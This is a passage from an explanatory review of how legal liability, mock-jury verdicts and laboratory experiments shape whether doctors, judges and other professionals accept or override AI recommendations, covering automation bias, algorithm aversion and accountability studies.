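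The argument combines a duty to use AI with a duty to obey it, and the case for the first is stronger. A court could find a hospital negligent for not running the software without finding every doctor who disagreed with the result negligent. Negligence concerns the care of one patient, and a doctor may have information about that patient that the software lacks. Suppose the AI flags a bleed, but an earlier scan that it never received shows a harmless calcium deposit in the same place. A radiologist who recorded that reason for disagreeing would have a good defence even if the AI was more accurate on average. A radiologist who recorded only a general impression that the scan looked normal would have a much weaker defence, and would also be more likely to be wrong.

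Berz argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that doctors have a duty to rely on an AI system only if their institution has endorsed it and they know enough about how it works to make an informed judgment about the patient in front of them. In Berz's view, better statistics alone are not enough to create that duty.

Price and colleagues expected the law to change in stages because tort law, which includes negligence, is conservative. According to HealthExec, they thought relying on AI would become a defence for doctors who gave unusual treatment well before rejecting AI became a fault. That intermediate stage would already favour deference to AI. If courts excused a doctor who followed wrong advice to give an unusual dose, the only case in the table that still led to liability would be wrongly overriding the AI.

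The legal scholar Sara Gerke led focus groups with 18 American and European surgeons. According to Medical Economics (2025), they did not regard AI as part of the current standard of care, but many expected it to become part of it. Where courts define the standard by custom, surgeons' views of normal practice are evidence of what the law requires. However, 18 surgeons are too few to show what the profession as a whole believes.

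### An Alabama case about heart screening

Courts have hardly begun to test these theories. In 2019, MedTech Dive reported that Price and colleagues saw little case law on medical AI, and in September 2026 Tacconelli and colleagues still gave the shortage of real cases as a reason for running experiments. The case that commentators cite, from Alabama, concerns screening software that rated test results according to set protocols, so it may not count as AI in the modern sense.

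Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* reproduces the state Supreme Court's opinion of May 2023. Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic for a heart evaluation in 2015 after his father died of a congenital heart defect. The two family doctors who owned the clinic ran a screening program licensed from a company called HeartWise. Clinic staff ran up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose software rated each result normal or abnormal. The software rated Sampson's heart ultrasound normal. One of the doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the actual ultrasound images. Sampson's mother testified that a nurse practitioner told him he was healthy. He died of a congenital heart condition 17 days after that appointment.

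Sampson's widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and the doctors. Bettelheim (2026) writes in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the developer was not liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. This was one of the court's reasons for rejecting the negligence claim against HeartWise, but the court also found no evidence that the company had entered data wrongly or used inaccurate protocols. The widow's own cardiology expert testified that the program was not meant for someone of Sampson's age and blamed the clinic for using it on him.

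The court revived a fraud claim against HeartWise over its advertising. It also reopened the negligence claim against the clinic and the doctors, who had never asked the lower court to dismiss it, so the opinion did not decide whether they had been careless. The case shows how a contract can leave the clinician with the legal duty to interpret a result. It gives no guidance on overrides, because the clinic accepted the software's result.

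### Mock juries and missed diagnoses

Because there are so few verdicts to study, researchers have turned to mock jurors, ordinary adults who read about a fictional doctor and decide whether the doctor was at fault. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes one such experiment, which the psychologist Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in NEJM AI in 2025. Every participant read about a radiologist who was sued after missing an abnormality on a scan. For 652 participants, the abnormality was a brain bleed in a stroke patient, and for 682 it was a cancer in the chest of a patient who later died.

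Each person read one of five versions. One did not mention AI. In two others, an AI system had also missed the abnormality, and in the remaining two, the AI had found it. One version in each of these pairs gave an error rate for the AI.

When the radiologist missed the brain bleed but the AI found it, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 50.0% when the AI also missed it. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%. The patient's injury was the same in each pair, but participants were more likely to side against a radiologist who had contradicted a correct AI than one who had agreed with a wrong AI.

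About 56% of mock jurors sided with the brain-bleed patient when there was no AI, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and 72.9% when the AI had found it. With roughly 130 people reading each version, the drop of about six points could easily be chance, but the rise of about 17 points is much less likely to be. An AI that missed the bleed therefore gave the radiologist little or no protection, while one that found it substantially weakened the defence.

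When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling participants how often its all-clears were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from half to one third. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein also reports that people who knew the error rate were more sympathetic to a radiologist who wrongly disagreed with the AI. His explanation is that people think of AI as magic until someone tells them that it makes mistakes. That fits the case where the radiologist disagreed better than the case where both missed the bleed, in which a low error rate might instead help the radiologist by suggesting that the bleed was hard to see.

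The verdicts allow a rough estimate of how far liability alone would move a decision. Suppose a radiologist is 55% sure that the AI is wrong, and that either mistake would injure the patient equally and lead to a trial. On the brain-bleed figures, following the AI then carries a 27.5% chance of injuring the patient and losing the trial (0.55 × 50.0%), while overriding it carries a 32.8% chance (0.45 × 72.9%). Overriding is therefore legally riskier, even though it is less likely to injure the patient. The radiologist would need to be 59% sure that the AI is wrong before overriding became legally safer, or 55% sure on the cancer figures. Both thresholds are close to the 50% that equal blame would produce, and well below the 80% that fourfold blame would produce.

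A radiologist looking at an alert faces a more lopsided choice, because few patients are likely to sue over the further tests that follow a false alarm. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Bernstein's co-author Grayson Baird argues that radiologists risk too much by disagreeing with AI, and that patients suffer anxiety and unnecessary follow-up as a result.

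The same reasoning favors overriding the AI when it gives an all-clear. Half of the mock jurors still sided against a radiologist who agreed with a mistaken all-clear on the brain scan, so agreeing with the AI is poor legal protection. Ordering an unnecessary scan probably carries little legal risk. Fear of lawsuits should therefore make radiologists reluctant to reject alerts but fairly willing to reject all-clears, a difference that an override rate combining the two would hide. This prediction depends on patients seldom suing over unnecessary tests, which McLaughlin and Spiess also assumed in their model of penalties. Bernstein's group did not ask jurors about a radiologist who accepted a false alarm or wrongly rejected an all-clear.

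### How the radiologist reached the decision

In a second experiment, Bernstein and colleagues varied how many times the radiologist read the scan and whether the first reading came before the AI's result. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the case, in which a 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. Doctors want to give the clot-dissolving drug t-PA, which is dangerous if the brain is bleeding. An AI system correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleed. The patient receives the drug and suffers irreversible brain damage.

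Some of the 282 participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The others read that the radiologist had looked twice, first without the AI and then with it. According to the abstract of *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had looked once, and 74 of 140 (52.9%) did when the radiologist had looked twice. A gap that large would arise by chance about twice in 10,000 experiments.

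The radiologist made the same wrong override in both versions, so mock jurors were also judging how carefully the radiologist had reached it. When the radiologist read the scan twice, the share siding with the patient was close to the 56% in the earlier experiment's version without AI. The experiment cannot separate the effect of spending more time on the scan from the effect of forming an opinion before seeing the AI's. According to the abstract, interpreting the scan before using the AI may be enough to make the difference.

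Bernstein describes the choice for hospitals as a trade-off between reading time and liability. A mock-jury experiment cannot show whether double reading also helps radiologists catch an AI's mistakes, and this one did not test whether double reading protects a radiologist from liability when the AI also missed the disease.

### Mock juries and treatment advice

Many AI systems recommend treatments rather than help radiologists interpret images. In March 2020, Tobia and colleagues ran an experiment based on the chemotherapy case of Price and colleagues, using a nationally representative sample of American adults. An approved AI system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every scenario. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could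 have made the same decision, with higher ratings meaning less blame.

Because the patient was always harmed, the experiment compares doctors who followed wrong advice from the AI with doctors who rejected correct advice. Tacconelli and colleagues, including Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, repeated it in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors, who stood in for the experts that German courts appoint.

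| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Followed advice to give the nonstandard dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | about 6.1 | 4.80 |
| Rejected the nonstandard dose and gave the standard one | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Rejected the standard dose and gave the nonstandard one | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

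The largest gap in 2020, between 5.77 and 3.87, overstates the penalty for overriding the AI, because the lowest-rated doctor had also departed from normal practice by giving five times the standard dose. When the dose was the same, doctors who had agreed with the AI scored 1.22 points higher than those who had overridden it, whether the dose was standard or nonstandard. Giving the standard dose raised the score by only 0.68 points. The participants cared about both, but they gave more weight to agreement with the AI than to customary treatment.

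The American participants in 2020 rated a doctor who followed unusual advice as slightly more reasonable than one who rejected it and gave the usual treatment, by 5.09 to 4.55. This conflicts with the legal analysis by Price and colleagues, whose table lists the doctor who gives the usual treatment as safe from liability and the one who follows the unusual advice as liable if the patient is harmed. If real jurors think as the participants did, customary treatment protects doctors from liability less than lawyers have assumed.

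The replication supports a weaker version of that finding. Americans in 2023 still gave the highest rating to following standard advice and the lowest to rejecting it. But with the dose held constant, agreeing with the AI raised ratings by only 0.42 points, about a third of the 2020 effect, and participants no longer clearly distinguished between following and rejecting nonstandard advice. Tacconelli and colleagues stress that the pattern has lasted, though the effect is now much smaller. Public opinion of AI may have changed, or the difference may come from a new survey panel and a differently worded question.

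German doctors were more lenient than either group of lay people, but they still rated rejecting standard advice as less reasonable (5.31) than following it (6.03). Unlike the lay participants, they found following nonstandard advice just as reasonable as following standard advice. The German public put less weight on the AI. With the dose held constant, agreeing with the AI raised their rating by 0.30 points for the standard dose and only 0.07 for the nonstandard one.

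Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of the people who finished the survey, mostly for failing comprehension questions. The results were similar with those people included. Both experiments used the same cancer case, so they don't show whether the pattern would hold for a decision made in seconds or for a treatment with less at stake.

### From a survey to a lawsuit

Unlike mock jurors, who read a short text online and answer alone, real jurors hear from experts on both sides and must reach a verdict together. One of those experts might explain why a competent doctor would distrust the AI. Expert testimony could reduce the penalty for an override, as disclosing error rates did in Bernstein's experiment, or increase it if jurors tend to believe whichever expert favours the AI. Tobia and colleagues identify this as an open question.

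Most malpractice claims settle before trial, so insurers, hospital lawyers and the patient's lawyers make many of the decisions that matter. Jury attitudes still affect settlements, because both sides bargain based on what a jury would probably do. The experiments also begin after the patient has sued, and there is no comparable evidence on whether a record of a rejected AI warning makes lawyers more willing to take a case. If it does, the true penalty for a wrong override is larger than the verdicts suggest.

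Every patient in these experiments was harmed, but a doctor who is still choosing a treatment can prevent harm. Tobia and colleagues note that a doctor who is extremely confident that the AI is wrong could sensibly override it, even though agreeing is legally safer, because preventing the injury also prevents a lawsuit over it. Liability should therefore matter most to doctors who are only moderately sure that the AI is wrong.

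The experiments measured how others would judge an override, and did not observe doctors making decisions. A doctor's willingness to override depends on what the doctor expects those judgments to be, and few doctors will have read about mock juries. Tacconelli and colleagues suggest that malpractice law reaches doctors mostly indirectly, through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers' rules. As a result, doctors could come to fear a lawsuit much more or much less than the verdicts would justify.

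### Blame for following the machine

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the way people absorb the blame when an automated system fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Htin cites a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 after its software failed to classify her correctly. The safety driver had been streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide.

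The Uber driver was not watching the road, so the case shows a failure to notice danger, not a reluctance to intervene. Htin's other example, of social workers who use a predictive algorithm in child welfare, is closer to an override. They can expect to be blamed for ignoring the data if they override the algorithm and a tragedy follows, or for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

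Blaming people for following a mistaken AI should make them less deferential to it. If they are blamed equally for overriding a correct one, their threshold for overriding stays where it would be without any blame. Holding operators responsible for a system's failures, known as the moral crumple zone, may be unfair to them, but it makes them unwilling to use their veto only if the penalty for wrongly overriding is even larger. Bernstein's figures suggest that radiologists who miss disease face this larger penalty. Half of the mock jurors sided against a radiologist who had agreed with a mistaken AI, and nearly three quarters sided against one who had contradicted a correct AI.

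People who expect blame whether they follow or override AI may protect themselves in other ways, such as by ordering more tests. In a 2025 article in JAMA Health Forum, Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers argued, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*, that hospitals expect doctors to use AI to reduce errors but leave them responsible for knowing when to override it. They called this an almost "superhuman" burden. They cited research in which people consistently held physicians more liable for bad outcomes than hospitals, AI vendors or regulators. They proposed that hospitals provide checklists for assessing AI advice, track which uses of AI turn out well, and let doctors practise on simulated cases.

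### Proposals to move liability away from doctors

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, wants the law to change. In late October 2026 it published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). In the framework, the AMA also criticizes indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, under which one party agrees to cover another's losses. Because of these clauses, a hospital can end up paying for a vendor's mistake before any court has considered who was at fault.

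Two weeks later the AMA called for legislation. Bettelheim reports four main demands:

- protection from liability for physicians when an AI product injures a patient although the physician used it as intended;
- compulsory liability insurance for AI companies;
- disclosure of each product's limitations and performance data;
- liability for hospitals, insurers and vendors when they require doctors to use a particular product and it causes a harmful error.

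The AMA reasons that doctors often cannot check what an AI system has done. A system might recommend a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician might have no way to verify those inputs. The demand for disclosure also fits Bernstein's results, since a doctor's lawyer can tell jurors about an AI's error rate only if somebody has published it.

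Hospitals generally support making developers and vendors responsible for monitoring how well their systems perform, because hospitals cannot easily find the flaws themselves. But the AMA would make hospitals liable too when they require the use of a product. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, has asked the US Food and Drug Administration to keep its current evaluation methods and avoid monitoring requirements that are out of proportion to a product's risk. Htin opposes making developers strictly liable, meaning liable even if they took reasonable care. Htin argues that strict liability would discourage innovation, might stifle open-source development, and would suit AI systems badly because they keep changing after release. Htin would instead presume that a developer was negligent unless it could show it had followed a recognised safety standard.

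Patients also have reason to worry. In the Alabama case, the licence assigned the interpretation of results to doctors, which helped HeartWise defeat the negligence claim. If a new law protected doctors and such licences still protected developers, an injured patient might have nobody to sue. The AMA's plan avoids this only if legislatures adopt the duties for developers together with the protection for doctors.

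The shield could also make doctors less willing to override. A doctor who follows a mistaken recommendation has used the product as intended and would presumably be protected. A doctor who rejects a correct one might not be, because the product did not cause the patient's injury. Based on the verdicts in the brain-bleed experiment, a doctor who cared only about lawsuits would override when more than 59% sure that the AI was wrong. If the law halved the risk of liability for following the AI and left the risk for overriding it unchanged, that threshold would rise to about 74%. If the law eliminated the risk for following the AI, the doctor would never override. A shield that also covered doctors who rejected a recommendation for a documented clinical reason would not have this effect.

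## Laboratory experiments on accepting wrong advice

To study how people decide whether to override advice, researchers give volunteers cases to decide, along with advice that is deliberately wrong in some of them. The researchers can then count how often volunteers accept the wrong advice. Mock jurors, by contrast, judge someone else's override.

Counting how often people accept wrong advice can overstate its effect, because some would have made the same mistake without it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, which tested trainee doctors on simulated breast-imaging cases, counted automation bias whenever a trainee's answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion, even if the trainee would have given that answer alone. Researchers therefore need a comparison group, and the size of the effect depends on which one they choose. Comparing people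 given wrong advice with people given none measures the harm done by the wrong advice, while comparing them with people given correct advice also includes the benefit of correct advice that they missed.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured how much correct advice helps and how much wrong advice hurts. Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered puzzles from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the most obvious answer is usually wrong. Some worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to be right on some questions and wrong on others. In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher than the unaided group when it was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study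 finds* puts accuracy with the faulty answers at roughly 31%. Only the comparison with the unaided group shows that more than half of the 40-point gap between correct and faulty advice came from the correct advice.

### Radiologists and planted errors

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiment with professionals, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct rating.

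| Reader's experience | When the suggestion was correct | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps may overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because part of each gap could come from correct suggestions helping the radiologists. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade magazine, notes that the researchers did not measure how the radiologists performed without AI.

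Following the suggestions was also more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. If someone knows only that a system's first ten suggestions were right, a standard rule of probability puts the chance that the eleventh is right at 11/12, or about 92%. A reader who is unsure about a mammogram has good reason to defer to a system with that record. Very experienced readers resisted the wrong suggestions more often, presumably because they had stronger evidence of their own.

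Experience mattered even more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had flagged a harmless vessel as an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23.3% with it. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% among the very experienced. Because the same people read the same scans both ways, the drop is a fair measure of the harm, though each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

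Eye movements can help explain why readers follow wrong AI advice, which a change in their ratings does not reveal. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which the AI wrongly cleared some mammograms that contained cancer. Median sensitivity, the share of cancers that a reader catches, fell from 71% to 39%. Radiologists also looked at these cases less often and for less time. This suggests they failed to notice the cancer, since a radiologist who had seen a tumour but was afraid to contradict the software would have no obvious reason to look at it less. The evidence is not conclusive, because a radiologist who had already decided to agree with the AI would also stop looking early.

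### Advice from chatbots

Chatbots can explain and defend a wrong recommendation in fluent prose, which might make it harder to reject. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested this in a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

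Physicians with the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with unaltered ones, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. These averages cover all six cases, including the three with no planted error. If performance on those three was unaffected, the drop on the other three was about 28 points. Physicians could choose whether to use the chatbot, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether physicians did worse with flawed advice than with none.

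In Shaw and Nave's third puzzle experiment, faulty answers from the chatbot still lowered accuracy even though participants earned money for each correct answer and learned after each one whether they had been right. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had misled them, so they were less likely to feel the doubt that might have led them to override it.

A person who uses the same system every day might learn when to distrust it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. In a preliminary test, people got 47% of the questions right, no better than guessing. Participants then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the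 assistant argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth conversation tested whether participants still took its advice.

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. Trust began high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. In the first experiment, assistants with a good record could then persuade people to accept false answers.

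Many overseers work without such feedback. A recruiter, for example, rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. Even after years in the job, these overseers may know little more about the system's accuracy than Jones's participants did after four conversations.

### When people reject good advice

Other experiments found the opposite tendency, which Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named algorithm aversion in 2015. In their experiments, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became reluctant to use it, even when it forecast better than a human did. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists distrust after past errors as one source of this aversion, along with overconfidence in one's own ability and a general discomfort with automation.

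The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied professionals' hiring and lending decisions in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). First, 528 people added up numbers for five minutes and played a game that measured how much borrowed money they would return. Then 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose one person to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs of these people. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had performed well.

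About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either AI than they did from their own choices. But when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they earned no more with AI than without it. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

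However, these frequent overrides did not cancel out the AI's biases. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. Those who used the generic AI tended to favour men and also discriminated against Italians. Participants overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences, so their overrides did not specifically target its discrimination.

In this experiment, unlike the medical ones, a recommendation counted as wrong if it was unfair. The generic AI was unfair but predicted performance more accurately than the fair one in the researchers' tests (about 91% compared with 84.5%), so participants who wanted to earn money had a reason to follow it. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of them, participants said they saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. This is closer to unwillingness than to automation bias, because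 these people could recognise unfairness and still put the company's interests first. But what 13 volunteers say about their work is weak evidence of what most professionals would do.

Weitzner's reputation model, in which workers override an algorithm to look skilled, probably does not explain the aversion here, because the participants came from online panels and had no employer to impress. They did believe they could judge an applicant's particular circumstances better than the AI could, especially the softer qualities that come out in an interview.

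Whether people accept too much advice or reject too much seems to depend mostly on whether they have their own grounds for doubting it. Wrong acceptances were common when people knew little themselves and could not learn whether the system was right, as with inexperienced radiologists or the puzzles that Jones's participants could only guess at. Rejection becomes more likely after people have seen the system fail, or when they have firm preferences and think they have information the system lacks. Personality matters too, since people who enjoy effortful thinking resisted wrong advice better in the experiments by Jones and colleagues and by Shaw and Nave.

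Feedback can improve or worsen people's judgment about when to rely on advice. After receiving it, Jones's participants stopped trusting an assistant that deserved no trust, but Dietvorst's participants turned away from an algorithm that was imperfect but still better than the alternative. Overseers need to know how the system's error rate compares with their own, and a few memorable failures are a poor guide to that.

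### Making people answer for their decisions

The experiments described so far give participants little reason to fear overriding the advice. Other experiments tell participants that they must justify their decisions. If people defer because they fear blame, this instruction should make them accept wrong advice more often. If they defer because they are not paying attention, it should make them check the advice more and accept wrong advice less often.

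Much of the early work was on aviation. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students performed tasks modelled on flying an airliner. Half the students had a computerised aid that told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that their instruments were always right. Across 100 events, the aid gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted. On average, students followed 3.92 of these, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

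The students thought the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so exaggerated faith in the machine does not explain their mistakes. They may not have looked at the instruments while busy with other tasks. Still, the students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall than those without it, by 88.67 to 83.68.

Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick later made some participants in a flight simulation accountable for their performance. According to *Check the box!*, which reviews this work, people checked the automation more and showed less automation bias when they were responsible for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

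The evidence from professional pilots is less clear. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) reported in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* that both students and commercial pilots who felt accountable verified the automation more. But when the researchers varied how accountable the pilots were, the pilots' performance did not differ significantly. Perhaps the pilots who felt accountable were more conscientious and would have checked more anyway. Airline pilots are also used to answering for their mistakes, so an extra instruction from a researcher may have added little.

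Two smaller experiments also produced conflicting results. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students had to distinguish friend from enemy in a simulated combat task, with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers held accountable.

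*Check the box!* found no such benefit in recruitment. Its 93 participants, mostly students, acted as recruiters and chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, a dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title. One group read that EU privacy law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their reasoning. Another read that similar systems had made errors. The warning about errors led people to check more, but the reminder of responsibility did not. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect. Still, the reminder was much like what an organisation might tell its staff in order to comply with the law.

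In these experiments, accountability sometimes led people to check more and sometimes made no clear difference. None found that it increased deference. Taken alone, these results are evidence against the idea that people follow wrong recommendations because they fear having to answer for an override.

However, the experiments held people accountable for accuracy, and the researchers had no reason to prefer one kind of mistake to the other. People therefore faced equal blame for wrongly accepting advice and for wrongly overriding it. The threshold model predicts more checking in this case, because equal blame makes checking more worthwhile without raising the threshold for overriding. It predicts more deference only when blame is asymmetric, and none of these experiments created that condition.

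Accountability to someone with a known preference could work differently. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that accountable people often work harder and decide better, but that trying to anticipate what a third party wants can make their decisions worse. A loan officer whose manager trusts the scoring system can easily satisfy the manager by agreeing with the system. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that making users feel accountable for their decisions can help reduce automation bias. On the threshold model, that advice is sound for a department that treats both kinds of mistake alike, but it could backfire in one that investigates only overrides.

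A more recent experiment, *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), varied how much choice people had and measured how responsible they felt. The 274 participants oversaw a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten emergencies, they saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI left six, four, two or one of the actions available. In the final emergency, every action led to a crash.

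Participants with only one available action felt less morally responsible for a crash than those in the other groups. Having two options instead of six made no significant difference. The number of options did not affect how responsible participants held the AI's developer. Participants with one option made better decisions than the others, because in the first nine emergencies the AI always left the correct action available.

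This matters for oversight because many systems offer a single recommendation that a person can approve or reject. If overseers feel less responsible for accepting a bad recommendation in such systems, they have less reason to search for errors. Faas and colleagues did not test whether people who feel less responsible search less. Participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions, but doing so could not resolve the emergency, so the low rate is weak evidence of whether they were willing to override.

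### How real work differs

Nobody in these experiments could lose a licence or a job over a decision, so they cannot measure how much fear of blame adds to acceptance of wrong advice. People may also have been less careful than they would be at work because there were no real patients. Doctors might accept wrong advice more often than the participants did if their hospital punishes overrides, and less often if they take great care over each patient.

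Errors planted in experiments are also far more common than errors in a system that an organisation would keep using. In Dratsch's experiment, the suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40 mammograms (30%), and the physicians in Pakistan received flawed advice in half their cases. If an overseer doubts 80% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones, 63% of those doubts are justified when 30% of recommendations are wrong, but only 4% are justified when 1% are wrong. The same person, with the same skill and courage, could therefore override sensibly in the laboratory and accept nearly everything at work.

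AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant over time if an AI seldom makes mistakes. Participants in an hour-long experiment with many AI errors have little chance to become complacent, so the experiment may understate the share of errors that people would accept in daily use.

Even if overseers miss a larger share of an AI's errors, there could still be far less harm if the AI errs less often. Suppose that an AI in an experiment is wrong in 30% of cases and people accept half of its wrong recommendations. They accept 150 wrong recommendations in 1,000 cases. If the same people later oversee an AI that is wrong in 1% of cases and accept 90% of its wrong recommendations, they accept nine wrong recommendations in 1,000 cases.

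## Comparisons of AI alone with AI under human review

Human review makes an AI system's decisions more accurate only if the reviewer's correct overrides outnumber the wrong ones. For yes-or-no decisions, the calculation is simple:

accuracy under review = accuracy of the AI alone + share of correct overrides − share of wrong overrides

In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, wrong overrides were about twice as common as correct ones, so review made the decisions less accurate. Overseers who learn that people like them override wrongly more often than correctly have a reason to stop overriding, even if nobody would blame them for a mistake. The strength of that reason depends on how researchers measured the overrides and whether the results apply to the case at hand.

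### Bail judges and a risk score

Outside the laboratory, it is usually hard to tell which overrides were correct. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found a way to tell for bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. They studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct, defined as missing a court date or facing a new arrest before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges could override it for any reason, and did so in 18% of cases.

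When a judge detains someone whom the algorithm recommended releasing, nobody finds out whether the override was right, because a person in jail cannot skip court. Researchers can therefore observe misconduct only among the people judges released. If judges are good at spotting risky defendants, the people they release will be safer than others with the same risk score. An estimate based only on those people would then make the algorithm look better than it is.

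Angelova and colleagues filled this gap by using the differences between judges. The court runs around the clock, and its judges work rotating shifts, so which judge hears a case is close to random among people arrested at the same time and place. Each judge therefore sees a similar mix of defendants, but some release just over 70% of them and others more than 95%. The estimate has four steps:

1. Choose a cut-off on the risk scale and keep only the defendants at or below it. These are the people the algorithm would release if it decided alone with that cut-off.
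2. For each judge, calculate the share of these defendants who went free and the misconduct rate among them.
3. Plot the judges on a graph of misconduct against release, draw the best-fitting line, and extend it to a release rate of 100%. Its height there estimates the misconduct rate if everyone below the cut-off went free, including those whom judges actually detained.
4. Repeat this for other cut-offs, to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

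By this method, 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if all of them went free. If only the roughly 84.5% whom the algorithm recommended releasing went free, the rate would be 13.8%. The method assumes that the line keeps the same slope up to 100%, but the line seldom has to extend far, because many judges release nearly everyone with a low score.

The last problem is that a cautious judge can have a low misconduct rate without being a good judge of risk, just as a bank that lends only to millionaires will see few defaults. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

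judge's difference = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at that judge's release rate

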